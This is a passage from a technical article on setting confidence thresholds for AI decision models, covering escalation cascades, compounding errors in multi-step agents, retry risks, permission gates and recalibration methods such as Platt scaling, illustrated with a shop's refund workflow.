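The right threshold also differs between models. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared five decision models and found that their confidence distributions differed so much that a single threshold would have escalated very different shares of the cases. They instead chose what share of cases to escalate and set each model's threshold to match. In Thoughtworks' small test, Laya's correct answers all scored below 0.67, so a threshold of 0.8 copied from a Jev tutorial would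 have escalated every one.

### Coverage and accuracy among accepted cases

Coverage is the share of cases that clear the threshold. Accuracy among accepted cases is the share of those that are right. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores rank answers well, raises accuracy. Suppose the shop scores 1,000 labelled tickets, with the costs of $50 for a wrong action and $2 for an escalation that always works:

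| Act at or above | Coverage | Accuracy among accepted cases | Wrong actions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40% | 99.0% | 4 | $1,400 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 97.3% | 16 | $1,600 |
| 0.85 | 75% | 95.1% | 37 | $2,350 |
| 0.70 | 90% | 91.6% | 76 | $4,000 |
| no threshold | 100% | 88.0% | 120 | $6,000 |

Escalating everything would cost $2,000, so thresholds of 0.85 and below are worse than having no model.

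The second row contains a trap. Accuracy among accepted cases is 97.3%, comfortably above the 96% that the cost rule requires, yet the threshold of 0.95 costs more than 0.99. The average includes the 400 easy tickets at the top. The 200 tickets between the two thresholds contain 12 of the errors, so they are right only 94% of the time. Acting on them costs $600, and escalating them costs $400. The cost rule applies to the tickets nearest the threshold, and a good average can hide a bad margin. (With 12 errors in 200 tickets, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%, so the shop should label more tickets from this range before settling the matter.)

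For the same reason, a test result is incomplete if it reports only accuracy among accepted cases. The InjecAgent gate made no errors at a certainty of 0.90, but it covered just 41.1% of the cases.

Some companies set the accuracy they need first, then see how much they can automate. The email security firm Abnormal removes suspected attacks from the inbox, so every false alarm hides a legitimate email. In *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, Abnormal tested 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails and measured the share of attacks each caught when 99% of its alarms were right. Most models, including every open model it hosted, caught only a small fraction. OpenAI's Decisions API caught a far larger share than the same company's GPT-6 Luna, prompted as a text-writing model at low effort, even though the two were level on a measure averaged over all thresholds.

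Abnormal's own fine-tuned model caught 65.5% of attacks at 99% precision when the firm picked the threshold on the test emails themselves. When it picked the threshold on held-out emails instead, precision fell to 98.6%, so false alarms rose from 1% to 1.4% of flagged emails, a 40% increase. Precision would be much lower on real mail, because the calculation assumes that half of all emails are attacks.

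### Passing uncertain cases to a stronger model

Having a person handle a ticket costs $2, which is expensive for an easy question that the cheap model answered with low confidence. Many developers therefore build a cascade, in which a cheap model answers every case and a stronger, slower one takes over when the first model's confidence is low. Escalated cases cost more than they would without the cascade, because the shop pays for both models.

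The second model can be wrong too, so Chow's rule needs another term. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best rule for two classifiers:

```
escalate if   P(second model is right) − P(first model is right)  >  c
```

Here c is the cost of calling the second model as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. If a call costs $2 and a mistake costs $50, c is 0.04. If the second model is always right, the rule becomes "escalate if p is below 0.96", which is Chow's rule.

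Most cascades look only at the first model's confidence. According to Jitkrittum and colleagues, this works as well as the best rule if the second model is equally likely to be right on every case. More generally, it works when the cases that the first model is least likely to get right are also the ones where the second model helps most. Two tickets show how it can go wrong:

| Ticket | First model right | Second model right | Gain from escalating |
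|---|---|---|---|
| vague complaint with no order number | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| clear claim under a long, complicated policy | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.23 |

With a threshold of 0.70, the cascade escalates the vague complaint, where the stronger model hardly helps, and leaves the policy question to the first model, even though the stronger model would help a great deal there. No improvement in the first model's calibration would fix this.

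Jitkrittum and colleagues produced three versions of the problem with image classifiers. In one, the second network was a specialist that classified dogs well and little else, but the cascade kept sending it images of other things. In another, some of the labels were random, so neither network could do better than chance on those images, but the cascade still passed them on because the first network's confidence was low. A refund policy that reviewers interpret differently would have the same effect, and the shop would do better to rewrite the policy than to pay for a stronger model. In the third, the test images contained far more of the rare classes than the training images had, and the larger network classified them more accurately.

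The proposed remedy was a small extra model that uses the first model's probabilities to predict whether the second would do better. It outperformed plain confidence in all three situations, but it needs labelled cases that both models have answered, and in one experiment it overfitted its training data and failed on new images.

Text-writing models show a similar pattern. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) built cascades from a pool of eight models and tested them on five sets of questions, including maths, general knowledge and programming. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same cost. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and at most 0.43 points in the rest.

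Bouchard's explanation is that confidence scores partly measure how hard a question is for every model. He proves a formula for how much accuracy a two-model cascade gains over escalating the same number of cases at random, averaged over all escalation rates:

```
gain = a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − 0.5)  −  a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − 0.5)
```

The two models' accuracies are a₁ and a₂. AUROC₁ measures how well the first model's score separates its own right answers from its wrong ones, and AUROC₂ measures how well the same score separates the second model's. If a₁ is 70%, a₂ is 85% and AUROC₁ is 0.80, the gain is 6.3 points when the score doesn't predict the second model's mistakes at all (AUROC₂ = 0.5). The gain drops to 2.5 points when the score predicts both models' mistakes equally well (AUROC₂ = 0.80), because both models get more of the escalated questions wrong. A good AUROC for the first model therefore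 doesn't guarantee that a cascade will be worthwhile.

Liu and colleagues asked models to spot errors in chatbot answers. Their results suggest that escalating from the decision model Jev to the text-writing model GPT-6 Sol could help more with violated instructions than with claims that conflict with a source text. On conflicting claims, Jev and Sol had nearly the same balanced accuracy (82.5% and 82.7%), but on violated instructions Jev reached 61.8% and Sol 78.9%. These are averages over all cases, so a developer would need to make the same comparison on the cases that Jev escalates.

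They also tried a cascade in an unusual order, where the most accurate decision model went first and passed its least confident cases to two weaker ones. This added 1.9 to 3.3 points on three of the five error types, so a weaker model can help if it makes different mistakes. They acknowledge that these gains are optimistic because they chose the escalation rates using the same cases they reported results on.

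*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) notes that earlier studies compared confidence with random escalation and with trained routers, but never with predictions based on the question's text alone. If the shop could predict Jev's errors just as well from whether a ticket mentions two orders, it could replace the confidence score with a one-line rule.

A threshold alone also doesn't control a cascade's error rate. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) argues that each stage needs its own error budget and a statistical check that it stays within that budget. Suppose Jev settles 60% of a shop's tickets with a 2% error rate, a language model settles 30% with a 5% error rate, and people settle the last 10% with a 3% error rate. The overall error rate is then 3%, and half of the errors come from the language model. *Reliable LLM-Based Edge-Cloud-Expert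 Cascades for Telecom Knowledge Systems* (2025) offers statistical guarantees of this kind for a cascade that ends with a human expert. Such guarantees hold only while new cases resemble the ones used to set the thresholds.

### Snowflake's test

Snowflake's *Thinking Fast and Slow* describes a cascade for a help desk. The software finds the three stored articles closest to a customer's question, and a decision model either picks one or declines. If it picks one, the customer gets the stored text. Otherwise Claude Sonnet 5.5 writes an answer from the same articles.

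The company tested two decision models and Sonnet alone on three synthetic cases, using three ways of searching the articles and repeating each combination five times, for a total of 135 responses. On one case, Snowflake's own Decision Fast chose the stored answer in all 15 calls, while the open model decider-2b escalated in all 15. The median response time was 340 milliseconds with Decision Fast, 1,649 with decider-2b and 1,656 with Sonnet alone.

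The fifteen matching results are weaker evidence than they look because the calls repeat one question, and a model tends to give the same answer to nearly the same input. The models disagreed on one of the three questions tested. Even if those had been a random sample of real questions, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. The result does show that two decision models can consistently take opposite paths on the same question, so replacing one with the other can change coverage a lot. It doesn't show which model is better. Snowflake implies that the stored article answered the question, in which case decider-2b wasted time, but a model that always picked an article would have looked just as good on this case. Snowflake, which sells Decision Fast, cautions that the three cases don't show general accuracy or savings.

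### Review bands and fixed rules

Many guides use two thresholds instead of one, with a review band between them, but a low score doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. Abnormal scores emails on a scale from safe to attack. Emails with high scores are removed, those in the middle are reviewed, and those with low scores reach the inbox because the model is confident that they're harmless. Waehner (2026), in *Jev by TypeSafe AI in Workflow Orchestration and Process Intelligence*, describes a scale of certainty, on which high-confidence decisions proceed, medium-confidence ones go to a language model, and low-confidence ones go to a person. Waehner's scheme doesn't suit the shop's raw yes/no score, because it would send a confident "no" of 0.03 to a person.

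Waehner's order makes sense if the least certain tickets are hard for every model, as Bouchard's results suggest they often are. But the language model has to be accurate enough on the middle band to justify using it there. If it costs a cent per ticket, a person costs $2 and a mistake costs $50, the language model is cheaper than the person only if it is right on more than 96% of those tickets.

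The band also has to be narrow enough for reviewers to handle. In the table above, the cheapest threshold sends 600 of every 1,000 tickets to a person, which takes 30 hours at three minutes each. PromptQL warns that reviewers rubber-stamp tickets when the band is too wide. The assumption that escalation leads to the right decision then no longer holds. The shop could instead escalate a fixed share of tickets, such as the 20% with the lowest confidence scores, to keep the workload steady. But the code would still act on the other 80%, even in a week full of unusual tickets.

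For irreversible actions, the cost rule gives thresholds so high that no score can be trusted to meet them. If deleting the wrong customer database would cost $1 million and a check costs $2, the code should act only above 0.999998. Testing whether scores that high are reliable would take well over a million labelled cases without an error. A rule that doesn't depend on the score is more sensible. DBOS, which makes workflow software, gives the example of a refund agent that pauses for an administrator's approval whenever an order exceeds a set amount. In freeCodeCamp's *How to Build an AI Support Agent*, ordinary Python code rather than a language model decides which tickets to escalate.

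Fortune (2026) reports a similar argument from researchers at T54, who write about a "guarantee gap" between AI that is probably reliable and the enforceable limits that people want before they hand over money. Better models make failures rarer but can't put a ceiling on the loss. Code can:

```
if order_total > 100 or auto_refunds_today >= 50:
    send_to_person()
elif refund_due >= approve_at:
    issue_refund()
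elif refund_due <= refuse_at:
    send_policy_text()
else:
    send_to_person()
```

The first line limits automatic refunds to $5,000 a day, even if Jev returns 1.00 for every ticket. It has to come first, or a high score would bypass it. But it also makes a customer with an obvious claim for $110 wait for a person, and it doesn't prevent the many small mistakes that stay under both limits.

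## How errors build up over many decisions

A threshold controls the error rate of one decision, but an agent often needs many right decisions in a row. Suppose a ticket takes 20 decisions, and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. If each is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, all 20 are right in about 67% of runs (0.98^20). At 96% per decision, this falls to about 44%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this formula for the task length at which the chance of an error-free run drops to one half. That length is ln(0.5) / ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. It is about 17 steps at 96% accuracy, 34 at 98% and 69 at 99%. For 95% of 20-step runs to be error-free, each step has to be right 99.7% of the time.

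Escalations add up in the same way. If 90% of cases clear the threshold at each of the 20 steps, only 12% of runs finish without being escalated to a person.

### Errors that occur together

These figures assume that errors are independent, and in an agent they usually aren't. If the order record in the agent's state belongs to another customer, the answers about the delivery date, the return and the refund can all be wrong. A model that misreads a clause of the refund policy may misread it every time it comes up.

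*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin example to show why calibrated steps don't guarantee a calibrated run. An agent takes two steps, each with a stated confidence of 0.5. Each step is right half the time, so both scores are perfectly calibrated. Multiplying them gives a 25% chance that both steps are right. But if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the true chance is 50%, and if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is zero.

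For two steps with accuracies p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

```
P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))
```

Positive correlation between errors raises the chance of a run with no errors, and negative correlation lowers it. With 20 steps that are each 98% accurate, the share of error-free runs can range from 60%, if no two errors ever fall in the same run, to 98%, if errors always occur together. The average is 0.4 errors per run in both cases. When errors always occur together, fewer runs contain errors, but every decision in those runs is wrong.

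Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, where the model Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps. They counted a step as right if it left the agent no further from its goal. Multiplying the average accuracies of the first 20 steps predicted that 49.0% of runs would be free of errors up to that point, but 62.2% were. Over 50 steps, 27.4% of runs were free of errors, compared with a predicted 13.9%.

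Assuming independence was too pessimistic there, but multiplying a model's reported confidence scores can be far too optimistic. If every score is 0.95 and the true accuracy is 0.90, the scores multiply to 36% over 20 steps, while the true chance of getting every step right is 12% if errors are independent. In a separate test on chains of four unrelated questions, Lin and colleagues found ECEs of 0.16 to 0.20 for individual steps and 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, overconfidence had about ten times as large an effect as the correlation.

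Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues tested language models on the simple task of keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason in text before answering didn't. Earlier mistakes can reach Jev only through the state. The experiment predates Jev and doesn't show how much such mistakes would affect it.

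### Why a second check may add little

Correlated errors make clean runs more common, but they also make repeated checks less useful. Suppose two gates each miss 10% of bad actions. If their misses are independent, only 1% of bad actions get past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.77, the formula above gives 7.9%, which is not much below the 10% that one gate misses.

Correlations of this size do occur between models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This is only a rough guide for gates, because forecasting errors differ from missed attacks or bad refunds. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations between accurate models, and between models that share a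 developer or a base architecture. Many decision models are adapted from Qwen, so a second one may make many of the same errors as the first.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured the effect of extra checks. Eight language models judged answers to MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and a third of the 11,015 wrong answers passed at least six of the eight. Using the majority vote of nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, instead of a single call raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, so the extra calls gave almost no benefit. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the share of questions the system got right by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. A developer needs labelled cases to find out whether extra checks will help.

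A check that uses different information is more likely to make different mistakes. For the refund, a warehouse scan of the returned parcel is probably a better check than a second model reading the same customer message.

### Retrying until a proposal passes

Many agents respond to a rejected action by proposing another. If a gate wrongly passes 2% of bad proposals and an agent makes five independent bad proposals, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. With ten proposals, it is about 18.3%.

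The gate's test results no longer describe the actions that the software carries out. Suppose that on 900 of 1,000 tickets, the agent's first proposal is right and passes the gate, and on the other 100, everything the agent proposes is wrong. With one attempt per ticket, the software executes 902 actions, of which 2 are wrong (0.2%). With up to five attempts, it executes about 910, of which nearly 10 are wrong (1.1%), so the error rate is about five times as high with the same gate.

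Confidence scores can become less reliable with each retry because easy tickets leave the loop after one attempt. Later attempts come from tickets the agent can't solve, so the base rate of good proposals falls with every round. Proposals scored 0.95 could be right 95% of the time on the first attempt and never on the fifth.

Iyengar gives a formula for the share of passed proposals that are right on a given task:

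```
share right = p × T / (p × T + (1 − p) × F)
```

Here p is the share of the agent's proposals that are good, T the share of good proposals that pass, and F the share of bad ones that pass. On a hard ticket with p = 0.10, T = 0.95 and F = 0.02, 84% of the proposals that pass are good. More attempts make a pass more likely, but they can't raise the 84%. With one attempt, the shop executes a right action on 9.5% of such tickets and a wrong one on 1.8%. With up to five attempts, these figures rise to 38% and 7%.

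Whether those extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistake does. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had language models write programs repeatedly until one passed a set of tests, then ran stricter tests on the result. When they included a penalty for wrong programs that had passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computing was free. It could be zero for weak models when the penalty was high.

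Real retries aren't independent. If the agent resubmits the same proposal, the gate will usually return nearly the same score, and the risk stays close to 2%. If the agent learns why its proposal failed and rewords it, the retries become a search for wording that passes, and the risk could exceed 9.6%. A developer can limit this risk by sending a ticket to a person after two rejections and by measuring the gate's accuracy separately for first and later attempts.

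### When an early mistake changes the question

Suppose the headphones customer also returned a kettle last week, and the agent looks up the kettle's order by mistake. Jev is then asked whether the policy entitles the customer to a refund on this order, and it returns 0.97, which is a good answer for the kettle. Even if every later score is calibrated for the state Jev was given, the shop can still refund the wrong product. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* describes this as an early choice "poisoning" the rest of the run.

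In Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld tests, among runs with an error, the first error came on average about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama-3.1-8B. At that step, both models gave their action an average confidence of about 0.85. In about six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, as measured by the number of steps left to complete the task. Yet only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps used to undo the error, though harder games could also cause both more errors and more failures.

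One remedy is to keep the original request in the state and check the early choice against it. Asking "Is `order` the order that `message` complains about?" could catch the kettle error, but asking about the policy can't.

### Confidence over whole runs

Because step scores can't simply be multiplied, several research groups have studied ways to estimate whether a whole run will succeed. They tested text-writing models, so the results don't carry over directly to decision models.

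Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A model solved each task as an agent, and the same model then reviewed the finished code and estimated the chance that it was correct:

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

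The estimates were also poor at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. Estimates made before the agent started, from the task and the existing code alone, did slightly better (0.53 to 0.64), but 100 tasks are too few to confirm the difference. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of its runs, by about as much in the successful runs as in the failed ones. All three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks before the work began, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

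Asking the reviewer to look for bugs instead of confirming that the code worked cut GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 and Claude's from 0.37 to 0.24. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

Lin and colleagues asked for an estimate of the chance of success at every step and compared each one with the final outcome. The table gives the average estimate minus the actual success rate, so positive values mean overconfidence. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require several searches.

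| Model and task | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +0.30 | +0.83 |

Overconfidence was greater late in the run in all four cases, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 estimates. On ALFWorld, successful runs tend to finish early, so the runs still going at step 45 are mostly failures, and the models' estimates didn't reflect this. A formula that used only the step number ranked Qwen's ALFWorld runs better than Qwen's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.755 against 0.533). Llama's confidence on ALFWorld tended to be higher in runs that failed (AUROC 0.293). Developers should therefore compare any confidence score for a run with a simple step counter before paying for the score.

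To produce better estimates, *Agentic Confidence Calibration* trained a small statistical model on 48 features of the token probabilities from the whole run, such as how they changed between steps. On HLE, a very hard set of exam questions, this reduced ECE to 0.031, from 0.686 for confidence based on the last step alone. AUROC rose only from 0.604 to 0.644. Most of the gain on HLE seems to come from learning that the agent usually fails, which brings the scores closer to the actual success rate but does little to identify the runs that will succeed.

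Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with a Brier-type reward that compares its confidence at each step with the outcome of the whole run. On ALFWorld, ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent got better at recognizing tasks it would fail, but had more difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A score like this could help a shop decide which tickets to give the agent, but would be less useful for deciding when to interrupt a run.

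### When no answer comes back

Some failures come from the code around the model. AWS's Strands Agents framework can use a classifier to choose which language model should handle a request. Its TypeScript documentation page, *ClassifierStrategy*, warns that some model providers ignore the setting that forces a choice from the list of candidates. Classification then, in effect, "fails silently", and the router always uses the first candidate. In the documentation's example, the first candidate is the fast model meant for routine work, so a user with a complex request would still get a fluent answer, but from the wrong model.

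The Python version of Strands Agents also accepts decision models. According to *strands.models.routing.classifier_strategy*, when a call times out, fails or returns an answer that isn't on the list, the router logs a warning and then falls back to the first candidate. The warning helps only if somebody reads the log. If each call has an independent 1% chance of failing, about 18% of 20-call runs include at least one fallback.

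Falling back to the cheaper model may be acceptable for routing, but in a refund workflow a missing answer can look like a confident one. If the code replaces a missing score with 0, the shop's rule treats it as a certain "no" and refuses the refund. In JavaScript this can happen even without that replacement, because an empty value (`null`) counts as 0 when compared with 0.05. A default of 1 approves the refund. A default of 0.5 still passes a threshold of 0.5, and in later analysis it looks like a real judgement. Hathidara's experiments recorded missing confidence values as 0.5. In one experiment the untrained model gave a readable value only 8% of the time, so its near-chance ranking probably reflects missing answers as well as bad ones.

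The code should check for an answer before it looks at the number:

```
if refund_due is None:
    send_to_person("no score returned")
elif refund_due >= approve_at:
    issue_refund()
```

The rest of the rule stays the same. Recording the reason lets the developer tell an outage from a rise in difficult tickets.

### Confidence and permission

An agent still needs permission to act, even when its confidence score is valid and well calibrated. Vercel's *Classify, then authorize*, a lesson in a programming course, has students build an agent that sorts requests for changes to a software library. A language model labels each request and records a confidence score between 0 and 1. Ordinary code then determines which actions are allowed, and any change to the library's public interface needs an approved specification.

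The lesson then asks students to deliberately break the approval step by letting any classification above 0.95 skip it. If the model confidently labels a request as a public interface change, the request goes through without review. The high score was strong evidence that the request needed approval, but the code used it as a reason to skip approval. According to Vercel, confidence describes the model's answer and doesn't authorize any action.

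In this exercise, a language model wrote the confidence as text, but a calibrated option probability would cause the same failure. A score of 0.99 for "the customer wants a refund" doesn't authorize the agent to pay one, and neither does 0.99 for "refund due" if the order is above the agent's limit. Tech Trenches describes an unofficial framework for Jev in which a language model proposes an action, Jev answers narrow questions about it, code makes the decision, and the system that runs the agent grants or withholds permission.

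Human approval is a weaker safeguard if the reviewer has already seen a confident answer. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, published in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group was right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. The experiment tested suggested categories, not confidence scores, so it is only indirect evidence about reviewers who see "0.97" beside a refund. A shop could hide the score until the reviewer has decided.

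### The case for checking every step

Decision models are cheap and fast enough to check every action, which was rarely practical with slower models. At Jev's price, 20 checks of 2,000 tokens each cost less than a fifth of a cent in total. At TypeSafe's claimed response times, they add between 1.4 and 10 seconds to a run.

Even a mediocre check can help a lot because errors accumulate over a run. Suppose each step goes wrong 2% of the time, and a check catches 80% of those errors and sends them to a person who fixes them. The error rate per step falls to 0.4%, and the share of 20-step runs without errors rises from 67% to 92%. If the check tends to miss the same errors as the agent and catches only 40%, the share still rises to 79%.

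Early checks are especially valuable. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Qwen succeeded in only 3% of runs with an early first error, and Llama in 6%. A check at the end would usually have come too late for those runs, as it would for actions that can't be undone, such as a payment.

False alarms also accumulate over a run. At a false-positive rate of 1.8%, the best result in the shell-command test, a gate would wrongly interrupt about 30% of 20-step runs at least once. If each interruption costs $2 of a person's time, the checks are no longer almost free.

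An intervention can also cause new problems. Tech Trenches reports that when the unofficial framework used Jev to narrow down an agent's tools, input tokens fell by 61%, but the agent lost access to tools it needed on synthetic multi-step tasks. After the developers listed which tools depended on others, Jev chose an acceptable tool in all 39 clear cases. They had tuned the system on those cases, so the result doesn't show how well it would perform on new ones.

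As in a cascade, the value of a check depends on the gain from intervening. Lin and colleagues recommend comparing how the run turns out when the agent stops, asks or changes course with how it turns out when the agent continues. Even a run with a 5% chance of failure may be worth interrupting if the next step is a large refund and a person can confirm it in a minute.

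## Correcting and monitoring the probabilities in use

Recalibration leaves the model as it is and corrects its scores. *Class 86*, a statistics lesson by William Briggs, gives the basic idea: if a model has often stated 0.9 and been right 70% of the time, its next 0.9 should count as 0.7. For the shop's refund scores, the work takes five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of tickets from the live workflow, scored with the same question, options and model version that the code uses. Have people decide the right answers without seeing the scores.
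2. Set half of the tickets aside.
3. On the other half, fit a function (a map) from the score to the observed frequency.
4. Apply the map to the tickets set aside and compare the corrected scores with the right answers, especially near the threshold.
5. Set the threshold again, this time on the corrected scores.

Related cases belong in the same half of the data, whether that half is used to fit the map or to test it. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, one crash report could supply up to 16 human judgments, so Rafe and Das split the data by report. Otherwise they would have tested the map partly on reports they had used to fit it.

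### Three kinds of map

Platt scaling, which suits yes/no questions, uses two numbers, a and b:

```
corrected p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × logit(p) + b)))      logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))
```

A logistic regression on the labelled tickets finds a and b. If a is below 1, the map pulls scores toward 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. A negative b lowers every score. With a = 0.8 and b = −0.2, the headphones ticket's 0.88 becomes 0.80, 0.95 becomes 0.90 and 0.99 becomes 0.97. The threshold based on the shop's costs was 0.96, so if raw scores have two decimals, the code should issue refunds only at 0.99 or more.

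Temperature scaling uses one number, T, and works for any number of options. It divides the model's raw scores by T before softmax, and *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) describes the usual way to choose T, which is to minimize log loss on held-out data. Jev doesn't return raw scores, but the developer can get the same result from the final probabilities:

```
corrected p_i = p_i^(1/T) / (p_1^(1/T) + p_2^(1/T) + ... + p_k^(1/T))
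```

With T = 2, the headphones ticket's routing probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 become 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10.

On a yes/no question, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b = 0, so it always leaves 0.50 unchanged. It wouldn't have been enough for the Texas crash reports, where Jev's probabilities were both too moderate and too high overall. The slope and intercept that Rafe and Das measured (1.63 and −0.82) would turn 0.50 into 0.31 and 0.90 into 0.94.

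Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. Suppose the shop has 100 labelled tickets at each of four scores, and the model was right on 62% of those at 0.70, 58% at 0.80, 85% at 0.90 and 97% at 0.99. Accuracy falls between 0.70 and 0.80, so the method merges those two groups and assigns both their average, 0.60. Scores of 0.90 and 0.99 become 0.85 and 0.97. This method can fit curves that Platt scaling can't, but it also fits chance variation in small samples, and merging gives the same probability to tickets that the model had ranked differently.

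All three maps need only the final probabilities. Other corrections need access to the model's internals, so they can be used with open-weight models but not with Jev. For example, *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) fits a logistic regression to the model's last internal layer to predict whether its answer is right.

Choice questions can use more flexible maps, such as Dirichlet calibration, which corrects each option's probability using the probabilities of all the others. ERR Novaator's *Uus meetod viib närvivõrgu enesekindluse tegeliku täpsusega kooskõlla* describes Markus Kängsepp's work on this method at the University of Tartu. It beat temperature scaling on images. With a hundred options and few labels, however, such a map can correct for errors that arose by chance and make new scores worse.

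### How many labels a map needs

Molas estimates that a few hundred labelled examples can be enough for Platt scaling. The evidence supports this estimate for common outcomes. On bank messages, Islam fitted a single temperature to 50 labels and cut Jev's median ECE on held-out messages from 0.092 to 0.059. With 400 labels it was 0.058. The extra 350 labels helped very little because 50 had already given close to the best temperature, and no temperature could correct the remaining error. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) also found that 50 examples gave large improvements on maths questions.

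With small samples, Platt scaling is usually safer than isotonic regression. *Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates the uncertainty of closed language models, tested both on subject areas that its estimator hadn't seen in training. Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.080.

Molas's estimate is too low for rare outcomes. If 2% of tickets are fraudulent, 300 random tickets contain about six frauds. Rafe and Das fitted separate maps only for crash circumstances with at least 20 positive labels, which excluded 5 of their 16. Ten of the other 11 improved. Finding 20 frauds at a 2% rate takes about 1,000 random tickets, or fewer if the developer oversamples suspicious tickets and weights them to correct for the oversampling.

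A few hundred labels are also too few to prove that the corrected scores are safe to act on. Fitting a and b uses every labelled ticket, but checking the error rate above 0.95 uses only tickets that score above 0.95, and it can take several hundred of them. Choosing a new threshold by trial on a small sample is also risky. Rafe and Das tried adjusting Jev's threshold for each circumstance but kept 0.5. The apparent gains were largest where they had only five positive labels, and the best threshold differed between the two halves of the data.

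When outcomes arrive slowly, a developer who knows the base rate can start with a simpler correction. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026) used one for Jev's weekly forecasts about the Nasdaq-100 stock index:

```
logit(corrected p) = logit(p) − average logit of past scores + logit(base rate)
```

If the shop's past scores average 0 on the logit scale (a probability of 0.50) but only 20% of refunds are due, shifting the average to match that rate lowers a score of 0.80 to 0.50. In the paper, this correction could start after four forecasts, whereas Platt scaling for Jev needed 26 known outcomes. The shift corrects scores that are too high or too low overall, but it can't correct scores that are too extreme.

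### What a map can't repair

A strictly increasing map keeps the tickets in the same order, so it can't improve how well a model's scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In the model-routing test, where Jev did no better than guessing, a good map would turn its scores of about 0.98 into 0.50. The scores would then be calibrated, but every request would go to a person.

A low ECE after recalibration can be misleading. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), which used 1,000 labels from each of nine datasets, Platt scaling often cut a version of ECE from above 0.400 to below 0.030, but the Brier scores stayed poor. This can happen when the scores carry little information, because the logistic regression then sets its slope, *a*, close to 0 and gives every case a probability near the base rate. Developers should therefore check *a*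 before trusting the new ECE. A negative *a* means the recalibration has reversed the ranking of the cases.

Scores of exactly 0 or 1 are also hard to correct. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, asked decision models whether search results answered a query and compared the scores with human judgments. Jev returned exactly 0 or 1 for 1,006 of 2,786 results, and 158 of those scores contradicted the human judgment. The logit of 0 or 1 is infinite, so the developer has to replace these scores before applying a correction that uses logits. Zhuang and colleagues used one in a million as the lower limit, which treats a rounded 0.004 as far more certain than it was. Replacing 0 with 0.005 would be more cautious. Temperature scaling leaves an option at 0 whatever T is, so it can't correct the scores for the bank messages where Jev gave the right category a probability of 0.

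A single map also can't correct errors that differ between groups. For example, a refund score of 0.80 may be too low on English tickets and too high on Spanish ones. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes fitting Platt scaling separately to clusters of similar cases. Separate maps require labels for each group, but they can also improve the overall ranking, because a Spanish ticket scored 0.85 may drop below an English one scored 0.80.

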